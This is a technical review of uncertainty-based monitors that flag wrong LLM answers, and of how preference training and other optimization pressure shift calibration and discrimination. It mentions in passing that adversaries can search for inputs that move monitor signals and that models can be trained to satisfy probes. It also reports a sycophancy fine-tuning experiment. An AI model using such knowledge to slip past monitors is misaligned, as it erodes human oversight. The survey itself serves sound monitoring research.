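# Uncertainty-based monitors under optimization pressure

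## What uncertainty-based monitors measure and how they can fail

A large language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers often cannot tell them apart. An uncertainty-based monitor is an automatic rule meant to catch the wrong answers by looking for signs that the model is uncertain. It consists of a signal, a threshold and an action. The signal is a number assigned to each output, such as the model's confidence that the output is correct. The threshold separates acceptable values from suspect ones. The action is to flag a suspect output, withhold it or escalate it to a person. For example, a pharmacy's question-answering tool might show answers with a confidence above 0.70 and send the rest to a pharmacist.

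Uncertainty-based monitors are attractive because they need no reference answer at the moment of use, but they do need the uncertainty signal to track correctness. Language models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, largely because of how they learn to predict text, though later events can weaken that link. Optimization pressure is any process (training, selection or an adversary's search) that favours outputs or models partly by how they affect the signal, whether or not anyone intends it to.

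### The signals

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over all tokens t.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what a central bank will do to interest rates. If the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4. A monitor usually averages the entropy over all tokens in an answer.

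Sequence probability uses only the tokens the model wrote and multiplies their probabilities. Long answers therefore score low regardless of quality. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Perplexity, a common variant, is the exponential of the negative of that average. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that some length bias remains, and that token-level probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about meaning. For example, "It's Paris" and "The tower is in Paris" split the probability between them even though they give the same answer.

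A related signal, P(True), requires a second query. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true".

Other signals come from randomly sampling several answers to the same question. Agreement is the share of samples that support the answer under review. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) computes it as one minus the fraction of ten sampled answers that contradict that answer. A separate language-inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, identifies the contradictions.

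Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of sampled answers. The monitor puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ (c_j / N) log (c_j / N),

where c_j is the number of answers in group j and N is the number of samples. Suppose a model answers the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" ten times. Seven answers place it in Paris, in various wordings, two in Lyon and one in Brussels. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, describe this count-based formula along with a variant that weights each answer by its probability. They also point out the expense. The best-known test of the method, by Farquhar and colleagues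 in 2024, drew ten answers per prompt, and the number of comparisons between answers grows with the square of the number of samples. Their own Bayesian estimator reached the same detection quality with 59% of the samples.

Verbalized confidence is the simplest signal to collect, since the model just states a probability of being right, but it is less clear how much that number means. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Responses in the three formats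 barely correlated (rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 26.8% of those cases when answers were scored.

A probe bypasses the output and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In the simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at some layer, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the developer fits w and b on questions with known outcomes. A probe can pick up features of the question instead of the state of the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual-recall settings, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

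| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Full next-token probabilities | Almost none |
| Sequence probability | Probabilities of the written tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Agreement | Text only | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only (count-based form) | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
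| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None, or one short query |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Almost none after fitting |

Most companies that sell access to frontier models do not expose token probabilities (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Comes from Experience*). Outside customers can therefore build monitors only from stated confidence and repeated sampling, while the model's developer can use everything in the table.

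### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge these signals by two different standards. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers: of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

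ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can have an excellent AUROC even when its confidence levels are far from its actual accuracy.

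The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Up to small binning effects, it equals reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how far the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy) plus a term that depends only on how often the model is right.

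The distinction matters in practice because the worse monitor can have the lower ECE. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement between samples. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten settings, it never rose above 0.50 after calibration. A weather forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also have a low ECE.

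Selective prediction comes closest to what an operator cares about. The system answers only when its confidence is high enough, and the operator looks at the error rate among those answers at each level of coverage, the share of questions answered. In *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores individual passages of text, rejecting the most uncertain 20% of passages lowered the rate of factual errors from 18.6% to 10.5%, as judged by human annotators. Zhang and colleagues estimate confidence partly from a model's record on similar past tasks. When they dropped the least confident 10% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's attempts at AppWorld, a test of software agents, the success rate rose from 80.5% to 89.2%.

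### Shift in scale and loss of discrimination

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, with a confidence of 0.80 in every correct answer and 0.40 in every wrong one. A monitor that flags answers with confidence below 0.70 catches every error and raises no false alarms. The developer then trains the model further, and its confidence goes up.

If confidence moves to 0.97 on right answers and 0.90 on wrong ones, the old threshold flags nothing, but the ranking is intact and a new threshold of 0.93 fully restores the monitor. This is a shift in scale. If confidence moves to 0.97 on all answers, any threshold flags either everything or nothing, which is an extreme loss of discrimination.

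| State of the model | Right | Wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Working threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shift in scale | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Loss of discrimination | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.5 | None |

With ten equal bins, ECE hardly changes across the three rows, although the monitor goes from perfect to repairable to useless. An operator wouldn't learn much from the alarms either, because they stop in both scenarios, just as they would if the model had stopped making mistakes. To tell these possibilities apart, the operator needs a fresh set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

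Recalibration is the standard fix for a shift in scale. The developer uses such a set of marked answers to fit a function that maps old confidence to new. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by a constant. In the example, a temperature of 3 lowers 0.97 to 0.76 and 0.90 to 0.68, which puts them on either side of the old threshold. Platt scaling adds a second constant, giving p′ = σ(a·s + b), where s is the log-odds of the original score. With a = 1.40 and b = −3.48, it brings the two groups back to 0.80 and 0.40.

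Neither method can restore lost discrimination, because both apply the same increasing function to every score, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that calibrating scores afterwards would therefore not alter results based on AUROC. For example, if every answer has a score of 0.97 and the true accuracy is 0.70, recalibration changes every score to 0.70. The ECE falls to zero, but the monitor still cannot tell wrong answers from correct ones.

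Real signals overlap, so the two kinds of damage usually occur together, and telling them apart can depend on small differences near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on questions with buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 60 or more out of 100. Of these, 118 had a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.4, and 81% of the 118 were right. A threshold of 90 would have flagged four of the 26 wrong answers. Any better monitor built on that signal would have to use small differences in confidence, such as the one between 97 and 99.

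### Detection in models that nobody trained against the signals

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 error detectors on 17 datasets with four openly available chat models. The models had been through ordinary post-training (the training that follows text prediction), so they had been under some optimization pressure, but nobody had trained them against the detectors. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models, as a baseline for how good the signals are before anyone optimizes against them.

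| Signal | Question answering, Llama-3.1-8B | Question answering, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Agreement (contradiction check) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
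| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks more certain in one pair out of four. A monitor with that score helps in deciding what to check first but is a poor sole safeguard. The probe leads on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-14B P(True) matches or beats it and needs far fewer resources. The task matters at least as much as the signal. In summarization, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models, while on tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B the same type of probe reached 0.93 and verbalized confidence 0.54. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and likewise found that results depend heavily on the task and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

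Semantic entropy does worse here than its reputation suggests. Its low scores probably reflect the implementation as much as the idea. Li and colleagues used five samples per question and had to substitute a different language-inference model for the grouping step. Other studies report values near 0.9 on some kinds of error.

In some newer and larger models, verbalized confidence works better than agreement among samples. Zhang and colleagues tested four such models on six benchmarks of reasoning, code and questions about images. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, verbalized confidence did better on all six, for instance with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement among ten samples did better on all six, in line with the results on small models. Across all models and benchmarks, verbalized confidence ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 in AUROC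 and from 0.03 to 0.39 in ECE. It is therefore a useful signal in at least some large models, but its reliability needs to be measured for each model and task.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on Apple devices and found an average stated confidence of about 99%, with an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics. This matches the bottom row of the worked example. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems. They let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its stated chances of success still ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.71. The training data could not have contained reference answers to these problems,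 which makes the result more impressive than the AUROC alone suggests.

### Errors that show no doubt

Even without optimization pressure, every uncertainty-based monitor misses falsehoods that the model has learned, because the model repeats them with full confidence. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes these errors from those caused by missing knowledge, randomness or unfaithful generation, which uncertainty signals can often detect.

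*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several methods detect self-consistent errors, defined as those where 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. Part of this drop follows from the definition, because errors selected for unanimous samples must have almost no semantic entropy. The declines for the other methods are more informative. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for sequence probability and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe of the model's activations, so the activations still contained some information about the errors that the samples did not.

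In families of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that these monitors miss. However, different models tend to make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

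The relation between a model's uncertainty signals and its errors can change even when its weights don't. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched written reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. In the same model, a high probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A monitor fitted to this probability in one mode would have ranked answers in the wrong order in the other.

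### Kinds of pressure and the meaning of survival

Optimization pressure comes on top of these weaknesses and takes several forms. Preference training rewards the answers that people or a proxy for them prefer, which may include answers that only sound confident. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a correctness check, and tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. Some training methods reward a model's own confidence directly, and others reward stated probabilities that match the true ones. Selection picks a model's most confident outputs, including any errors among them, without changing the model. An adversary can search for inputs that raise or lower the signal. A developer can also train a model to satisfy a probe and then keep using that probe as a monitor.

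A monitor survives optimization pressure if the answers above its threshold have a clearly lower error rate than the full set, and there are enough of them for the application. Operators must also be able to reset the threshold from a modest number of newly graded answers each time the model changes. A monitor can meet these conditions despite a large rise in ECE, and an improvement in ECE doesn't guarantee that it meets them.

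## How preference training changes calibration

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. When it answers a question directly, its confidence usually matches how often it is right. Before releasing a model as a product, developers usually add preference training, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. This makes models more useful and often more accurate, but tends to make them overconfident.

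For an uncertainty-based monitor, the size of that overconfidence matters less than whether the model's confidence has also become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Why a base model's confidence tracks correctness

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Over many passages, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibrated next-token predictions.

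This accounts for good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. It is less obvious why a model should also be calibrated on the meaning of longer answers, since its probability for "Paris" is spread over many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. It groups sampled answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and takes the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right, so that groups with a 70% share are right 70% of the time.

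Suppose instead that the largest group is right only 60% of the time when its share is 70%. The model could then lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording in that group by 0.64 whenever the group has a 70% share, and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. This would reduce the group's share to 60% and the average loss by about 0.02 per question. A well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement.

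The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. Take all questions on which the model has confidence c and accuracy a, and multiply the probability of the largest group by e^τ before rescaling. The average loss changes by

ΔL(τ) = log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

At τ = 0, the slope of this function is c − a. The function is convex, so if that slope is zero, no other value of τ gives a lower loss. If it is not zero, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. The adjustment is therefore useless exactly when confidence equals accuracy.

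Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family lowers its loss. They prove that, for such adjustments, a model is locally loss-optimal if and only if it is calibrated, and that this holds for any model and any way of grouping the answers. They also prove, more generally, that a model is close to locally loss-optimal if and only if it is close to calibrated.

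The paper assumes that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Without this assumption, the theorem does not show that real models are calibrated. An earlier theoretical result gives the assumption some support by showing that if small networks can compute a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments. However, real training does not minimize the loss exactly.

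The adjustment must also be easy to learn, which is not guaranteed for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model must shift probabilities from the first word, before the phrasing is fixed. It therefore needs an estimate of what its final answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such an estimate at every point in the answer needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would find it.

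If the account is right, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Researchers can check this prediction without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it on school mathematics with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict the model's eventual answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on succeeded. The add-on did worst when the model reasoned step by step, and calibration was also poor there.

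The guarantee also covers only questions that resemble the training data. According to the paper, even base models would probably be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What preference training optimizes instead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

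−log σ(β · [log r(y_w) − log r(y_l)]),

where r(y) is the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the starting one.

Neither method compares an answer's probability with how often that answer is right. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely and evaluators prefer A in 70% of comparisons. A model trained with cross-entropy to predict the evaluators' choice would settle at 70% for A. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β · gap) = 0.7, where the gap is the difference in brackets above. With β = 0.1, the gap is 8.5, which makes A about 4,800 times as likely as B and gives it a probability of 99.98%. RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model fits the same judgments and its penalty is equally strong. Real training usually stops well short of this point but moves towards it. Xie, Liu and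 Yao (2026) similarly argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO can push preferred answers towards certainty because it depends only on relative probabilities.

The loss-optimality argument therefore no longer applies after preference training, though Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not rule out a calibrated RLHF or DPO model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, uses cross-entropy, so the argument still applies to questions like those in the fine-tuning data.

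Confidence that a model expresses in words faces a different pressure, because a reward model's scores can depend on tone. The 2024 paper *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this by attaching high or low confidence scores to answers that evaluators had rejected. An ordinary reward model consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, although low confidence would have suited a bad answer better. A recalibrated reward model scored the low-confidence version higher, and language models trained with the corrected rewards were better calibrated.

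*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares the scores that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to different phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The reward model therefore penalized expressions of certainty, but it penalized hedging more. Human readers relied on plain statements 86% of the time, statements with an expression of certainty 89%, and hedged statements 10%. At the maximum sampling temperature, which flattens the model's token probabilities, models still produced more expressions of certainty than hedges. Correcting the probabilities may therefore leave the wording as confident as before.

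### Measurements before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) provided much of the early evidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The larger models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with the number of worked examples in the prompt. In a brief comparison, models were overconfident after RLHF, but temperature scaling, with a temperature of 2.5, largely corrected this on several tests. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

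A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described the same change in a much more capable model. On part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training but matched it much less closely afterward.

Nakkiran and colleagues examined open-ended answers on a larger scale, in over 650 evaluations. They tested base and post-trained Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they drew 50 answers and computed confidence from the largest group. They also varied the prompt, asking for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning.

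Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, so good calibration on this measure did not depend on ability. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Comparing the base Mistral-7B model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT followed by DPO helps separate the effects of the post-training stages. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This fits the loss-optimality account, in which calibration worsens when training stops using cross-entropy. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage and one DPO recipe, and it measures calibration error without showing whether the DPO model's confidence ranked its answers any worse.

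Like post-training, step-by-step reasoning can upset calibration. It made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 attempts was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 30 of the 50 attempts agree, confidence is 0.60 even when such answers are right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of harder problems. A threshold set on school mathematics could therefore let through many errors on competition problems. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that different training methods make confidence informative at different points in the reasoning, so it also matters where an operator reads the signal.

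### The chat template and the model's own answers

People usually reach a post-trained model through a chat template, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Studies of post-trained models have normally included this template, so it could have caused some of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the template from that of post-training. It tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, covering two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ran the tuned models both with and without the template.

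The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs.

| Signal | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Most of the increase came from the training itself, whichever signal the researchers used. The template usually added a little more, although it reduced the error of P(True) in three of the six models. The bottom three rows are not directly comparable with the top row because they come from a harder test, in which the model had to judge all four options in turn, three of which were wrong.

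The averages hide large differences between models. With tuning and the template, the ECE of the answer letter rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Since the tuned models had gone through their developers' entire post-training, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss of calibration came from preference training and how much from SFT or reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

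Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depended on who appeared to have written it. They showed each model the same answer twice, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.16 on average for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for verbal labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

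Models also assigned inconsistent confidence to the four options of a single question. Their confidence should add up to 100%, since only one option is right, but the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the signal, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

A developer can reduce this bias without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.26 for verbal labels. It also helped on school mathematics and open-ended questions. It is less clear whether this makes a better monitor, because the study does not report AUROC. However, the bias raised confidence unevenly. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 0.60 when presented as the model's own. This unevenness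 could make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, in which case the reframing would also recover some discrimination.

### Fine-tuning for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Preference training can encourage it, since people often like to hear that they are right. If a model learned to agree regardless of the facts, its confidence might predict correctness less well, even on questions where the user had expressed no view.

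Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with an exaggerated version of the pressure. Using reinforcement learning, he gave Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and took away a point for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and words that expressed certainty could add up to half a point. After 750 training steps, he measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions. For comparison, he fine-tuned a copy of the model on correct answers to trivia questions.

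| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The 0.006 increase over the starting model was well within the range of chance (p = 0.38) and would barely affect a monitor even if it were real. The training may have been too weak to cause a collapse. In a check before training, the starting model corrected two of three planted answers, which suggests that it had already been instruction-tuned. If so, any damage from earlier preference training would be present in all three rows.

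Sahoo then fitted a correction to each model's probabilities using 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. The sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. He points out that this is still above the 0.037 of the model fine-tuned on correct answers, but it is below the starting model's 0.060 after the same correction. The experiment offers little evidence that sycophancy training does lasting damage to confidence on ordinary questions. It does not settle what happens when a user states a wrong answer and the model agrees, which is where a monitor would be most useful.

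### A study in which calibration improved

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports a result that goes against the pattern. On GSM8K, instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.28, compared with 0.65 for the base model. The difference is large, but several features of the study make it compatible with the other findings.

The paper does not clearly state whether it computed ECE from token probabilities or from the confidence that the models stated in words. The loss-optimality argument does not apply to stated confidence, because a base model learns to predict what people write, including numbers after the word "confidence", and this doesn't specifically train it to report its own chance of being right. If the ECE was computed from token probabilities, the base model's probabilities were almost useless on this task, since their correlation with correctness was only 0.035.

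The task also matters, because GSM8K problems normally take several steps and base models are not reliably calibrated when they work through steps before answering. Higher accuracy alone could also produce most of the improvement. For example, if both models were overconfident throughout, with an average confidence of 0.95, and the base model solved 30% of the problems while the tuned model solved 67%, their ECEs would be 0.65 and 0.28, the same as in the study. These accuracies are hypothetical, but an overconfident model can't have an ECE of 0.65 unless it gets most problems wrong.

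Finally, the prompts strongly affected the confidence the models stated. Cataneo gave the tuned model an outside hint that its answer had a 25% chance of being right. The model reported 25% when told to use the hint, 42% when asked to explain the figure first, and 65% when simply asked how confident it was. The base model followed a direct hint almost perfectly but reported 90% when asked to choose the lower of two values. An ECE based on such statements could change greatly with the phrasing of the question.

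The study shows that post-training can lower calibration error, especially in a small model that starts with poor accuracy. It is weak evidence against the usual decline in calibration on direct answers, where base models start out well calibrated and have more room to get worse.

### How much of the drift is a shift in scale

ECE can't distinguish a shift in scale from a loss of discrimination, so the most useful studies report AUROC, ideally both before and after preference training.

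*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) measured how well the probabilities of 14 chat models rank correct answers above wrong ones on five multiple-choice datasets. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their probabilities often remained informative. The AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.82 for Llama 3 70B, but 0.62 for Mixtral 8x7B and only 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance. More accurate models tended to rank their answers better (correlation 0.83), while calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy.

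The researchers also tried a simple repair, using just 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold below which the models could abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost either one or two points. Abstaining substantially improved the scores, so operators with a reasonably capable chat model may need very little new data to reset a threshold on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. They tested no base models, however, so their results can't show how much of that information was lost.

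In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B with SFT and with DPO on the same data, then measured confidence on seven tasks. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, seven tasks | AUROC, GSM8K |
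|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 |

DPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but made the average ranking slightly worse. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, although the model's confidence was no less extreme. An operator who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the signal had become more useful.

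The small drop in average AUROC also hides large differences between tasks, and almost all of it came from GSM8K. Gains and losses on the other six tasks nearly cancelled out. For example, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.85 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and fell from 0.82 to 0.76 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The GSM8K result rests on relatively few errors, since the DPO model solved 94% of the problems, but the drop is large enough to count as a loss of discrimination and would have made a monitor for that task much weaker.

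This experiment only approximates ordinary preference training, because its preference pairs came from the tasks' correct labels rather than human judgments, and its starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. Training on human preferences could damage the ranking more, because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which is closer to the ordinary case, reports that RLHF generally worsened Llama-70B's probabilities on both ECE and AUC, a measure of how useful confidence is for ranking answers. At least some of that model's drift was therefore more than a change of scale.

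Even a pure shift in scale can be awkward to correct if most confidence values end up near 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A reviewer with time to check half of the answers could easily choose a suitable threshold for the fine-tuned model, but for the starting model the threshold would have to be above 0.9, where tiny differences in confidence determine which answers get checked.

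A single correction may also fit some outputs better than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that predicting a separate temperature for each token improved calibration after RLHF by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods. The change in calibration therefore seems to vary with the text, which would make it risky to reuse a threshold set on one kind of question for another.

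These results suggest that much of the drift in answer probabilities is a shift in scale, at least for capable models on short, direct questions. The loss of discrimination is often small, but it can be severe on particular tasks. There is less evidence about confidence stated in words. Published reports also provide little evidence about current models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the documentation of nine recent releases or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them.

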